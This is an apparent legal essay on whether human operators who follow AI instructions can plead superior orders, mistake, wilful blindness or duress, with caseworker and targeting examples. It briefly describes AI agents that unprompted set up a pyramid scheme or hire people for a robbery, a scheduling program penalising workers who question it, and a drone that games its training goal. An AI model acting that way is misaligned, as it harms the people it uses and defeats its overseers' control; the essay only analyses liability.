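In his 2023 article, Walker-Munro considers human orders that rely on information from autonomous military systems. He argues that soldiers still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, but that they must now be more alert to the possibility that an order is unlawful, especially when such a system is involved, and be willing to ask. He limits the duty to factual errors, excluding moral disagreements. Soldiers therefore need a way to check the system's information, for example against satellite images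 or with observers on the ground. Training in how a system reaches its decisions would help them, but they don't need a deep understanding of the software, just as airline passengers trust an autopilot without knowing how it works. Outside combat there may be more time to check, but a wrong recommendation can be just as deadly, for example if it leads rescuers to leave civilians to drown in a flood.

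This duty is more suitable for an officer who sees the system's output than for a soldier who sees only the resulting order. A gun crew given a set of coordinates has little to check them against. If armed forces want the crew to share the duty, they also have to give it the information it needs to check the coordinates.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), raise the question of whether a machine could give an order to a human combatant, but they focus mainly on whether a machine should refuse a human's order. They propose that future AI systems check human orders against the law of war and look for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. Several independent components would each check one thing, and the system would reject an order that failed these checks. The law of war requires commanders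 to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Grimal and Pollard conclude that armed forces with such systems will sometimes have a legal duty to use them.

They compare this kind of refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's mistake. The comparison also shows the danger. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

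Programmers would also have to choose a standard for refusal, and countries disagree about it. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO software project because he thought it might support the Iraq war, which he considered illegal. The court relied on his freedom of conscience. An American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 for much the same reason. He failed to persuade a court and left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. Grimal and Pollard expect the machines to reflect such differences.

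A machine that checks whether orders are lawful would also affect the liability of the soldiers who carry them out. If it flagged an order and the commander went ahead, a soldier who had seen the warning could hardly claim nothing had seemed wrong. If it didn't flag the order, soldiers might take that as clearance, even if the machine lacked the fact that made the order unlawful. The order would still be unlawful, but a prosecutor would find it harder to show that an ordinary soldier should have noticed.

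### Whether punishment can replace authority

The ICC was willing to apply Article 33 to a member of the armed groups that controlled Timbuktu, so insisting on rank and legal powers may seem artificial. If a real hierarchy with real punishments is enough, perhaps it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program gives the instruction.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, describe workplaces where this argument has some force. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices direct workers to the items they must collect. Workers need the devices because an algorithm assigns storage locations and nothing has a fixed place. Logistics software assigns routes to long-distance lorry drivers, while sensors monitor their speed and driving, and some infractions can bring automatic penalties. Sparrow and Henschke call such teams minotaurs, after the creature with a bull's head and a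 man's body, because a machine does the cognitive work and humans do the physical work, whereas in a centaur the human is the head.

Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs to become common in war. The US Army was then developing a headset to show soldiers tactical data, and had asked industry about adding AI that detects targets and helps plan missions. If such a system can draw on many sensors that a soldier cannot see, a soldier who overrides it may endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke predict that its advice will acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". The pace of war may add to that force. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, warns that the advantages of faster AI may pressure armed forces to delegate more and more of their operations to it.

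Psychological force and institutional force have different legal consequences. A headset's advice has psychological force as soon as soldiers feel they must follow it. It gets institutional force only when somebody in the army makes it an offence to ignore the advice, and that person has then issued a human order to follow it. Similarly, a haulage company decides which infractions its software will penalise. The armed groups in Timbuktu lacked recognition, but people gave the orders and ran the courts. The argument from punishment therefore shows that an operator can be part of a real hierarchy with a duty to obey, but not that the software holds a rank in that hierarchy.

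Sparrow and Henschke come to a similar view. They note that a team led by a machine may itself be under human command, and one would hope that human officers commanded any AI system that led a squad. They suspect that the law will eventually hold a human further up the chain of command responsible for what such teams do. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) want to guarantee that such a human exists by requiring immediate human approval whenever a system designates or engages a target.

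The hardest case for this view is a penalty that nobody chose. Suppose a company trains a scheduling program to maximise output, and the program starts giving fewer shifts to workers who question its instructions. No manager decided to punish questions, and perhaps none knows about the pattern. The workers are under real pressure, but nobody has ordered them to obey, so they would have to plead duress instead of superior orders. Their employment contracts may oblige them to follow reasonable instructions, but that obligation is to the employer.

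### Deferring to whoever errs less

An operator could drop the claim to have acted under orders and argue instead that it was right to defer because the system makes fewer mistakes. The philosophical basis for this argument is Raz's theory of authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. In a passage reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, he says the normal way to show that someone has authority is to show that the subject is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following the authority's directives than by relying on his own judgement. Raz adds that people should then let the directive replace their own assessment of the case, instead of treating it as one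 more consideration.

If this applies to AI systems, an operator should obey the system whenever it errs less often than the operator does. Suppose the caseworker and her system each decide whether to stop or continue payments, and exactly one answer is correct in each case. The system is right 95% of the time and she is right 85% of the time, and her chance of a mistake is the same whether or not the system has made one. In 10,000 cases, the system will be right and she will be wrong in 1,425 (95% × 15%), and she will be right and the system wrong in 425 (5% × 85%). If she overrides the system in all 1,850 cases where they disagree, she will be wrong in 77% of them.

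If the wrong is so plain that caseworkers are right 99% of the time, and the system is still right 95% of the time, then in 10,000 such cases the system alone is right in 95 and the caseworker alone in 495. The system is now right in only 16% of their disagreements, so deferring to it would usually be a mistake.

In general, if the system's accuracy is *m* and the operator's is *h*, the system is right in this share of their disagreements:

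*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

The share is above one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*, and below it whenever *m* is smaller. This supports the manifest illegality test without assuming that soldiers or officials have good judgement in general. Even people who should normally defer are more reliable than the system when an act is plainly wrong, so the argument for deference implies that they should not defer in those cases.

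A mixed policy is therefore best. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases are plain and the accuracy figures are as before. A caseworker who always follows her own judgement makes 136 mistakes, and one who always follows the system makes 50. One who follows the system except in the plain cases makes 46. The gain is small, but it comes from avoiding mistakes that almost anybody would have noticed. *Against Deference to Authority* criticises Raz along these lines. It argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when they have reason to, probably leads to better results than excluding their own judgement.

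### The jailer and the caseworker

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund defends a stronger duty, which can apply even to people who know the order is mistaken. He imagines a jailer, Jason, who watched a trial on television and knows the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. Estlund thinks Jason may protest but should not let the prisoner escape, because the verdict came from an honest attempt, through a competent procedure, to decide who deserves punishment. He calls this the honest mistake standard, and extends it to an executioner and then to soldiers whose democratic government wrongly but conscientiously judges that a war is just. But Jason may not torture a prisoner on anyone's orders, since that would be wrong even if the prisoner were guilty.

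Estlund accepts that Jason might be more reliable than the court, but he doesn't think this would give Jason authority. People reasonably disagree about who is wiser, so he thinks reliability gives authority only to procedures that they could generally accept. On this view, 95% accuracy would not by itself give a system authority.

Estlund also considers what would happen if citizens simply voted on whom to imprison. Jason could no longer say that someone else had taken care of the question of guilt, because nobody had. Similarly, the law requires a benefits official to consider the man's reason, but the system can't read his letter, so if the caseworker defers to the system, nobody considers his reason. She is more like a juror than a jailer, because her judgement is part of the procedure that is supposed to make the decision fair. A payments clerk who carries out the stop after the caseworker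 has approved it is closer to Jason's position. If the caseworker has read the letter, she resembles a jailer who saw the crime and knows the prisoner didn't commit it. Estlund thinks there might be an exception to the duty to obey in that case.

Estlund's argument is controversial even when applied to human authorities. Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023), in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, object that Estlund and Massimo Renzo, who defends a similar position, do not adequately distinguish gravely wrong orders that are binding from those that are not. *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025) defends Renzo's argument against those who reject it because of the moral gravity of killing. Anyone defending AI instructions on these grounds would have to answer the same objections and show that the system is part of a procedure people could accept.

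### What average accuracy leaves out

The calculation assumed that the caseworker's errors and the system's are independent, which is rare in practice. The same misfiled document can mislead both. The caseworker also usually sees the system's answer before forming her own. Sparrow and Henschke cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

But this doesn't help an operator who wants to override the system. If the system is 95% accurate and the caseworker is 85% accurate, the system is right in at least 75% of their disagreements, and that share rises as they make more of the same mistakes. Overlapping errors do more damage when the two agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 75 of 10,000 cases. If she misses every error the system makes, both are wrong in 500, and her approval adds no protection. An office that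 defends its decisions by saying that a human approved them needs to know whether its own number is closer to 75 or 500.

A more serious objection is that a system's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular case. Suppose that 5% of files contain an important scanned letter. If the system is right in 40% of those cases and 98% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 95%. But if a caseworker who opens the letters is right 85% of the time, the system will be right in only about 11% of their disagreements over these files. If she knows that the system can't read scans, she has good reason to overrule it here, even if she trusts it in general.

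In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains that, on Raz's view, people are justified in following directives only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, and she criticises his theory for this condition. It is hard for a caseworker to meet, because she may have only the supplier's figure for the system's average performance and may never learn which of her decisions were wrong. A long run of good results can't make up for this missing knowledge because, as Walker-Munro warns, a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance.

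The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the first example, the system was right in 1,425 disagreements and wrong in 425, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. Suppose the same ratio holds when the system recommends stopping payments and the caseworker would continue them. If wrongly stopping a disabled man's income does more than 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly paying him for another month, she should keep paying him while she checks, even though the system is probably right.

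Even when the reliability argument succeeds, it supports a different plea from superior orders. *The Death of the Legal Author* distinguishes practical authorities, which give people reasons to act, from theoretical ones, which give them reasons to believe something. A reliable laboratory test is a theoretical authority because it gives a doctor reason to believe that a patient is ill, but a positive result isn't an order to operate. An accurate AI system has the same kind of authority, so its accuracy helps to show that the operator's belief was reasonable, but not that the operator had a duty to obey.

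### Applying manifest illegality to AI outputs

Courts could still apply the manifest illegality test to AI instructions, because the test depends on what an ordinary person in the operator's role would see, not on who or what gave the instruction. Suppose a targeting system directs a gunner to fire on soldiers, and he can see that they have dropped their weapons and raised their hands. Anyone in his place would know that shooting them is a crime, and the system's accuracy record would not excuse him. The same is true if a system recommends beating a detainee. Grimal and Pollard report that the Canadian military gives this act as an example of a manifestly unlawful one.

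Most outputs reveal much less. A targeting system might display a location and the words "military vehicle". If the label is correct, the strike may well be lawful. If the vehicle is really a bus full of civilians, the strike would kill them, but the screen looks the same. The soldiers at My Lai could see that they were shooting infants, but a gunner many kilometres from the bus can't see the passengers, however conscientious he is. The strike is wrong because the label is false, so he can't recognise the wrong by applying the manifest illegality test.

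Human orders can contain factual errors too, as in Vallini's example of the pilot and the weapons depot. But the problem is likely to be more common with AI, because armed forces use it largely to supply the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. Sparrow and Henschke argue that machines can sometimes choose targets without difficult legal judgements. For example, every enemy tank in a particular battle may be a legitimate target, so the system only has to recognise tanks. The lawfulness of each strike then depends on whether the target is really a tank.

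Either kind of wrong can occur in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworker's screen reads: "Claimant was in hospital on the review date. Stop payments without considering the reason." The instruction is unlawful on its face, and a trained caseworker would know it. Neither her manager's order to follow the system nor the system's 95% accuracy would do much to excuse her for following it.

Now suppose the screen shows: "Missed review. No reason received. Stop payments." If the man had given no reason, stopping his payments would have been lawful, so the instruction doesn't look wrong. The manifest illegality test therefore doesn't count against her, but it doesn't clear her either. The letter was in the file, and her excuse depends on whether she read it and, if she didn't, whether she should have.

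## What the operator knew or should have known

A plea of ignorance concerns only the operator's own mind, so it fits cases involving AI more easily than a plea of superior orders, which depends on a relationship between two people. If the caseworker believed that the disabled man had given no reason for missing his review, it makes no difference in principle whether she got that belief from a manager, a misfiled note or an AI system.

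### Mistakes of fact

Many American states have drawn on the American Law Institute's 1962 *Model Penal Code*. The Code distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under it, people cause a result knowingly if they are practically certain that they will cause it. A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires, as vLex's *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains.

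If the caseworker honestly believed the words "No reason received" on her screen, she did not act knowingly, even if it was foolish to trust them. If it never occurred to her that a letter might exist, she wasn't reckless either. She may still have been negligent. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, but ordinary carelessness is enough in a civil court.

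An operator's knowledge may be easier to prove after an AI system's instruction than after a spoken order, because the software may record which documents she opened and for how long. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, quotes a warning that medical software alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations so often that they start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, and that the software keeps a record when they do.

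International criminal law usually requires the prosecution to prove more. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the ICC requires intent and knowledge unless a crime has its own rule, and that negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. A gunner who fires on a bus full of civilians because his system labelled it a military vehicle does not intend to attack civilians, so he is probably not guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, however careless he was. A national court might still convict him of a lesser offence.

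### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so they can later deny knowing it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not.

The jobs that AI agents now advertise resemble the one in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in Mexico offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell noticed a special compartment in the car but did not investigate it, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana inside. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as positive knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court described the doctrine more strictly, requiring that a defendant both believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate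 steps to avoid learning of it.

A caseworker comes close to meeting both conditions if she sees a hospital letter in the file, guesses what it is about, and leaves it unopened so that she can approve the stop. She may meet neither if she leaves it unopened because she has forty more files to finish that day. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes is not enough, because that general fact doesn't make a mistake in this man's file highly probable.

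The Code's exception for actual belief protects operators who trust a system too much. If the caseworker sincerely thought that the system had read every letter, she did not know what this one said, even if her colleagues would have thought that belief absurd. Automation bias can therefore be an answer to a charge that requires knowledge, but it is a poor answer to a claim of negligence.

### Negligence and foreseeable errors

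Operators accused of negligence have a weak defense if they say that nobody can foresee what a complicated AI system will do. Selbst points out that a system with a single purpose causes familiar kinds of harm to familiar kinds of people. If a diagnostic tool fails, a patient gets the wrong treatment, which doctors have always had to guard against. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies similar reasoning to lawyers who file invented citations. Fabrication is a predictable result of how language models work, so lawyers cannot claim it was unforeseeable, and they are responsible for whatever they sign.

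Reasonable operators also have to catch absurd outputs. Selbst borrows an example of a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned that the quickest way to the centre was to fly out. If the same program had instead given directions to a person with a joystick, that person would have been to blame for following them.

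The harder cases involve plausible outputs. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, so the user can't easily tell a brilliant output from a mistaken one. Selbst thinks the errors are still foreseeable in the traditional legal sense, since everyone knows that some will occur. But a person who can't tell whether a particular choice will do harm can't avoid the harm by being more careful. If it was reasonable to use the tool, he thinks courts can only hold the user liable for all such errors, which amounts to strict liability, or for none, which leaves the victims without compensation. He expects courts to prefer the second option.

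### Knowing that some outputs are wrong, but not which ones

Suppose the caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations to stop payments in a year, and knows that 5% are wrong but can't tell which. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 100 is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. If she approves all 1,000, she can expect to stop about 50 people's payments unlawfully. Error rates like this are realistic, since journalists have reported a rate of about 10% for one military targeting system.

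She doesn't intend any of these wrongs, if intent means aiming at them. Whether she commits them knowingly depends on whether a court considers each decision separately or the whole year's decisions together. Each time she stops someone's payments, the probability of a mistake is only 5%, far from a high probability, but over the year she is practically certain to wrong somebody.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that knowing statistically that an activity will injure someone is usually much less culpable than knowing that one will harm a particular person. A company that builds skyscrapers can be almost certain that some of its workers will be injured, yet the law doesn't treat it as having knowingly injured them. Each of the company's acts carries a small risk and serves a worthwhile purpose, whereas someone who plants a bomb in a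 crowded station commits a single act that is almost certain to kill. The bomber certainly kills knowingly despite not knowing who will die, so the company's lesser culpability can't be merely because its victims are unknown.

The caseworker's position is more like the builder's, because she makes 1,000 separate decisions. The manager who orders the office to adopt the system makes one decision that will almost certainly cause about 50 unlawful stops. The argument for adding up the errors is therefore stronger against people who deploy a system than against those who approve its outputs one at a time. Even so, a prosecutor would have to explain why the manager differs from the builder, which would depend on whether the manager had good reason to accept that many errors.

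Coco considers a general who uses an autonomous weapon in a city, although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon destroys a school. The ICC's general rule requires that defendants either mean to cause a result such as civilian deaths or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have demanded a high degree of certainty. Knowing that the weapon sometimes errs is probably not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, treated recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard the general could be guilty, because he accepted that this might happen.

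Recklessness fits statistical knowledge better than the other standards, because it means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Whether a risk is justified depends on its size, the seriousness of the harm, the benefit of going ahead and the burden of checking. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes ways to measure what companies know, gives the example of a company that deploys self-driving cars in snow after testing their vision system only in sunshine. If the company's own simulations showed a high error rate in winter conditions, it is reckless.

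In the benefits office, most of the errors are in a small group of files. If the figures used earlier also hold for recommendations to stop payments, 5% of the files contain an important scanned letter, and the system is wrong in 60% of those files and 2% of the others. Among 1,000 recommendations, that makes 30 errors in the 50 files with letters and 19 in the other 950.

Suppose checking a file takes five minutes and always reveals any error in it. The caseworker could check the 50 files with letters in a little over four hours, or about eight minutes for each error found. Checking the other 950 would take 79 hours, or more than four hours for each error found.

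If the operator knows that the system can't read scans and sees a scanned letter in a file, she knows that the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Approving it without opening the letter is reckless, because the risk of error is large and she could remove it with five minutes of reading. A prosecutor could even argue that she acted knowingly because she was aware of a high probability of error, although the *Model Penal Code* does not specify how high the probability must be.

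If nobody told the operator about the scans, she may not even be negligent. The blame then falls on whoever tested the system and did not warn her, or on whoever should have tested it but did not.

Selbst's dilemma does apply to the 19 errors in the other files, because nothing distinguishes them from correct outputs. An office could reasonably decide that 79 hours of checking is too much. It could also decide to do the checking, since four hours of an official's time per error may be reasonable if a wrongful stop costs a disabled person three months' income. The caseworker can't make that choice alone, because her employer decides how many files she must finish.

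Her employer's demands also raise the question of how attentive a reasonable person must be. Selbst discusses partly automated cars, whose drivers must stay ready to take over at any moment, something people do badly. A court could require extraordinary attention, which would discourage people from using the technology, or only the attention an average driver can manage, which would leave more victims uncompensated. The same choice arises for an office that allows two minutes per file, except that the office can give its staff more time.

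### Strangers who work for AI agents

If a human criminal uses an AI agent to pay a passer-by to hand in a sealed form, the passer-by may be an innocent agent, and the law can treat the criminal as having handed in the form personally.

Under Australia's federal criminal code, a person is liable for a crime committed through an innocent agent only if they had the mental element for every part of the offence and "procured" the agent's conduct. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the code from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that procuring means intentionally bringing the conduct about. It describes an English case from 1840 in which a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the law attributed the boy's act to her.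 A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to recruit unwitting helpers could be liable in much the same way, even if they never chose or met the helpers.

Krook works through five scenarios in which an AI agent hires people for parts of a crime. In one, a user tells an agent "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. In another, a user wants to rob a bank, and the agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. Krook concludes that the AI agent is not liable in any of the five scenarios, and the table gives the conclusions about the humans involved.

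| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime unprompted | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
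| Several agents pass on instructions | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts 20 parties, of whom one is clearly liable, ten might be liable and nine are not, and sees a clear need for reform. But the AI agent accounts for five of the nine because it appears once in every scenario. The unidentified user is also a doubtful example, since someone who orders a crime is guilty even if the police never find them. The first scenario is the worrying one because there may be nobody to convict, though the table can't show how often this would happen.

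The last column is the most reliable part of the analysis, because in all five scenarios the hired people's guilt depends on what they know. English law supports this by requiring accomplices to know the essential facts that make the act a crime, and Krook quotes a 1950 judgment to that effect. If one person rents the van and another teaches lock-picking, a court can't treat each as knowing what the other knew.

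Krook also misreports the English case *Cogan and Leak*, which he uses to show that a mistaken belief can protect an innocent agent. Leak had persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Krook writes that Cogan was not charged, but the trial court convicted him of rape because his belief that she consented was unreasonable, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*. The Court of Appeal cleared him in 1975 because, under the law at the time, a man who really believed the woman consented was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable, according to the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another*. The court upheld Leak's conviction.

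Since 2003, English law has required a belief in consent to be reasonable, so Cogan would probably lose his appeal today. Similarly, an AI agent's assurance that a job is legal may protect a gullible worker from a charge that requires proof of knowledge, but not from one where the worker must have taken reasonable care or held a reasonable belief.

Krook also relies on a 1985 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, for the rule that people who join in one crime are liable for another they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Jogee* (2016). The Criminal Bar Association (2016) explains that foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. So a hired driver who thinks a job might be part of a robbery is not automatically an accomplice. But some offences have a lower threshold. In Britain, a person who moves criminal money commits money laundering if they merely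 suspect where it came from.

Krook suggests that hired helpers are generally immune if the user decides not to rob the bank. That was broadly the law in 2006, when the Law Commission published the report he cites. The Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to assist a crime intentionally, or in the belief that it will happen, even if nobody commits it.

Krook proposes strict liability for hired people where the risks of working for AI agents are common knowledge. This would close part of the gap by convicting people who had no reason to suspect anything, such as the passer-by with the sealed form. Krook notes that the police may want to pursue the hired person when they can't identify any other human, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that liability may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much they controlled. Krook's other suggestion, a duty to take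 reasonable care, is fairer. It would require inquiries from someone an agent asks to receive a huge transfer of money, but not from someone asked to deliver a cold drink.

### Mistakes of law and advice from chatbots

The operators discussed so far were mistaken about facts. A mistake about the law is not normally a defence, but the *Model Penal Code* allows for offences whose definition requires defendants to know that their conduct is illegal. American tax crimes often require this knowledge. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a pilot who sincerely believed that his wages were not taxable income did not evade tax "willfully", even if his belief was unreasonable.

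Section 2.04(3) of the Code also protects people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement must come from a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for that law. The defendant has to prove the reliance. The exception exists for fairness, because a state should not tell people that something is legal and then punish them for doing it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), overturning a protest leader's conviction because officials had told him he could demonstrate across the street from a courthouse.

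Legal systems differ on when mistaken legal advice excuses someone who relied on it. English courts generally treat bad official advice as a reason for leniency, not as a defence. German law excuses people who could not have avoided their mistake about the law, and relying on a competent and impartial lawyer's advice can sometimes meet that test. In the United States, advice from a private lawyer normally doesn't excuse the person who followed it, partly because people could otherwise look for a lawyer who would tell them what they wanted to hear.

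A commercial chatbot's answer is private advice at best. A user can get a second opinion by rephrasing the question, so shopping for a convenient answer is much easier than with lawyers. Even a German court would probably ask why the user thought the chatbot was reliable. The chatbot's answer could still help in a case like Cheek's, where an honest belief is enough.

A government's own chatbot is harder to classify. New York City introduced the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All of this was illegal. The city's website warned that the answers might be wrong and were not legal advice.

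If each of these breaches is a crime and the Code applies, a shopkeeper could at least argue that the chatbot's answer was an official interpretation, because the city is responsible for its own rule that shops must accept cash. A restaurant owner who took tips would have a weaker case, because state law also governs tips and the city does not enforce that law. Both would have to show that their reliance was reasonable despite the warning, and that an answer can be official even though no official wrote or approved it.

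Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied an older kind of tool in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). The American tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers questions and gives answers that officials wrote in advance. Blank and Osofsky found that such tools can present complicated law as simple, and that taxpayers generally can't hold the authority to the answers. They worry that people who can't afford an adviser are worst affected. A prepared answer seems more like an official statement than MyCity's answers do, because someone in the agency chose its wording. But the fairness argument applies to both, since people reasonably expect a government to know its own rules. A government that wants to rely on a warning should explain why it offers legal information that it tells people not to trust.

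### The caseworker and the office chatbot

The caseworker could make either kind of legal mistake. Suppose she learns from the letter that the man was in hospital, then asks the office's chatbot what to do. It wrongly answers that a hospital stay is not a good reason for missing a review. She believes it and stops his payments.

The invented offence applies only to officials who know that the claimant is entitled to the benefit. The caseworker knows the facts but misunderstands the benefit rules, so she doesn't know that the claimant is entitled. Under the Code, a mistake about the law can rule out a mental element just as a mistake of fact can. An English court reached a comparable result in 1974, when it cleared a tenant named David Smith of criminal damage. He had torn out panels and flooring that he had installed himself, without realising that they now belonged to his landlord, so he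 did not intend to damage anyone else's property.

Now suppose the chatbot tells her that the man is entitled to his money but that officials commit no crime by withholding it. She knows everything the offence requires her to know, and her only mistake is about the criminal law. To be excused, she would need the exception for official statements. An office chatbot is unlikely to qualify, because a benefits office is not normally responsible for interpreting the criminal law for its staff.

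## Duress and pressure to comply

Suppose the caseworker has read the hospital letter and knows the man is entitled to his money. She stops his payments anyway, because she is afraid of what will happen to her if she refuses. She can't plead ignorance, so she has to plead duress. Whether the plea succeeds depends mainly on what she feared, and in some countries also on who or what threatened her.

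### The elements of duress

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), English courts consider whether the defendant acted because she reasonably believed she had good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing her characteristics, would have done the same. Usually only age and sex count as relevant characteristics, though pregnancy, serious disability or a recognised mental illness may count too. The court makes no allowance for someone who is merely easy to pressure, so an operator cannot rely on finding machines unusually intimidating.

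The leading modern case on duress is *Hasan* (2005). A man convicted of aggravated burglary said that a drug dealer with a reputation for violence had threatened to harm him and his family. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored his conviction and set out the limits of the defence, which Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006) summarises. The threat must be against the defendant or someone close to her, and it must directly cause the crime. The defence fails if she could reasonably have avoided the crime, for example by going to the police. Lord Bingham thought there was little doubt that she could have done so unless she expected the violence almost immediately.

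The person making the threat must also demand the crime. In *Cole* (1994), a man robbed several building societies because a loan shark had threatened him and his girlfriend. The Court of Appeal rejected his duress defence because the loan shark had told him to repay the money, not to commit a robbery.

Duress is never a defence to murder in England, even for someone who only helped the killer. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Howe* (1987). Other legal systems differ on this point.

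| System | Threatened harm | Charge of murder | Defendants who exposed themselves to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English common law | Death or serious injury | No defence | Excluded if they should have foreseen threats of violence from criminal associates |
| *Model Penal Code* | Unlawful force against a person | Defence possible | Excluded if they were reckless, and sometimes if they were negligent |
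| Australian Commonwealth Code | Any harm | Defence possible | Excluded if they joined the threatener to do the kind of thing they are charged with |
| Rome Statute | Death or serious bodily harm | Defence possible | No express exclusion |

The *Model Penal Code* keeps the standard of a person of reasonable firmness but doesn't require the threatened violence to be immediate. The Australian Commonwealth Code, which governs federal offences, departs further from English law. The Attorney-General's Department's *10.2 Duress* explains that the defendant must reasonably believe that someone will carry out the threat unless she commits an offence, that she has no reasonable way to make the threat ineffective, and that her conduct is a reasonable response. People must therefore sometimes endure the harm instead of committing the crime.

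The Irish commission illustrates the difference with an example from an English judge. A fugitive threatens to bankrupt a man's son unless the man drives him to the airport. The man has no defence in England, because nobody has threatened violence. Under the Australian Code, a jury could decide that driving the car was a reasonable response.

### The case of Dražen Erdemović

Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old Bosnian Croat who had joined the Bosnian Serb army, he said, to feed his family. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit went to a farm near the village of Pilica. Buses brought in Muslim men who had surrendered, and soldiers lined them up in groups of about ten with their backs to the firing squad. Erdemović said he wanted no part in it. According to his testimony in *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998), a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former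 Yugoslavia (ICTY), his commander told him he could hand over his rifle and stand with the victims. Erdemović, who had a wife and a baby son, began to shoot. The soldiers killed about 1,200 men that day, according to the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997). He estimated that he had killed about 70 of them.

The tribunal's investigators did not know about the massacre at the farm until Erdemović told them. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. In November 1996 the judges sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he appealed.

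In October 1997 the Appeals Chamber ruled by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. The ICTY's *The Appeals Chamber Rules that Drazen Erdemović Should Enter a New Plea* (1997) summarises the reasons of two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah. They found no settled international rule. Civil law countries generally allowed the defence for murder and most common law countries did not, but all agreed that someone who acts under duress deserves less punishment. The two judges therefore considered the likely consequences of each rule. If duress excused killing, criminal leaders could protect their men from punishment by threatening them. They also thought the law could expect more courage from soldiers, who accept the risk of death as part of the job. Judges could still do justice to a coerced soldier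 by reducing his sentence, if necessary to nothing.

The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, dissented. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, argued that if international law had no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress had to apply. He identified four conditions:

- The accused faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
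- The accused had no adequate way to avert it.
- The crime was not out of proportion to the threatened harm.
- The accused had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

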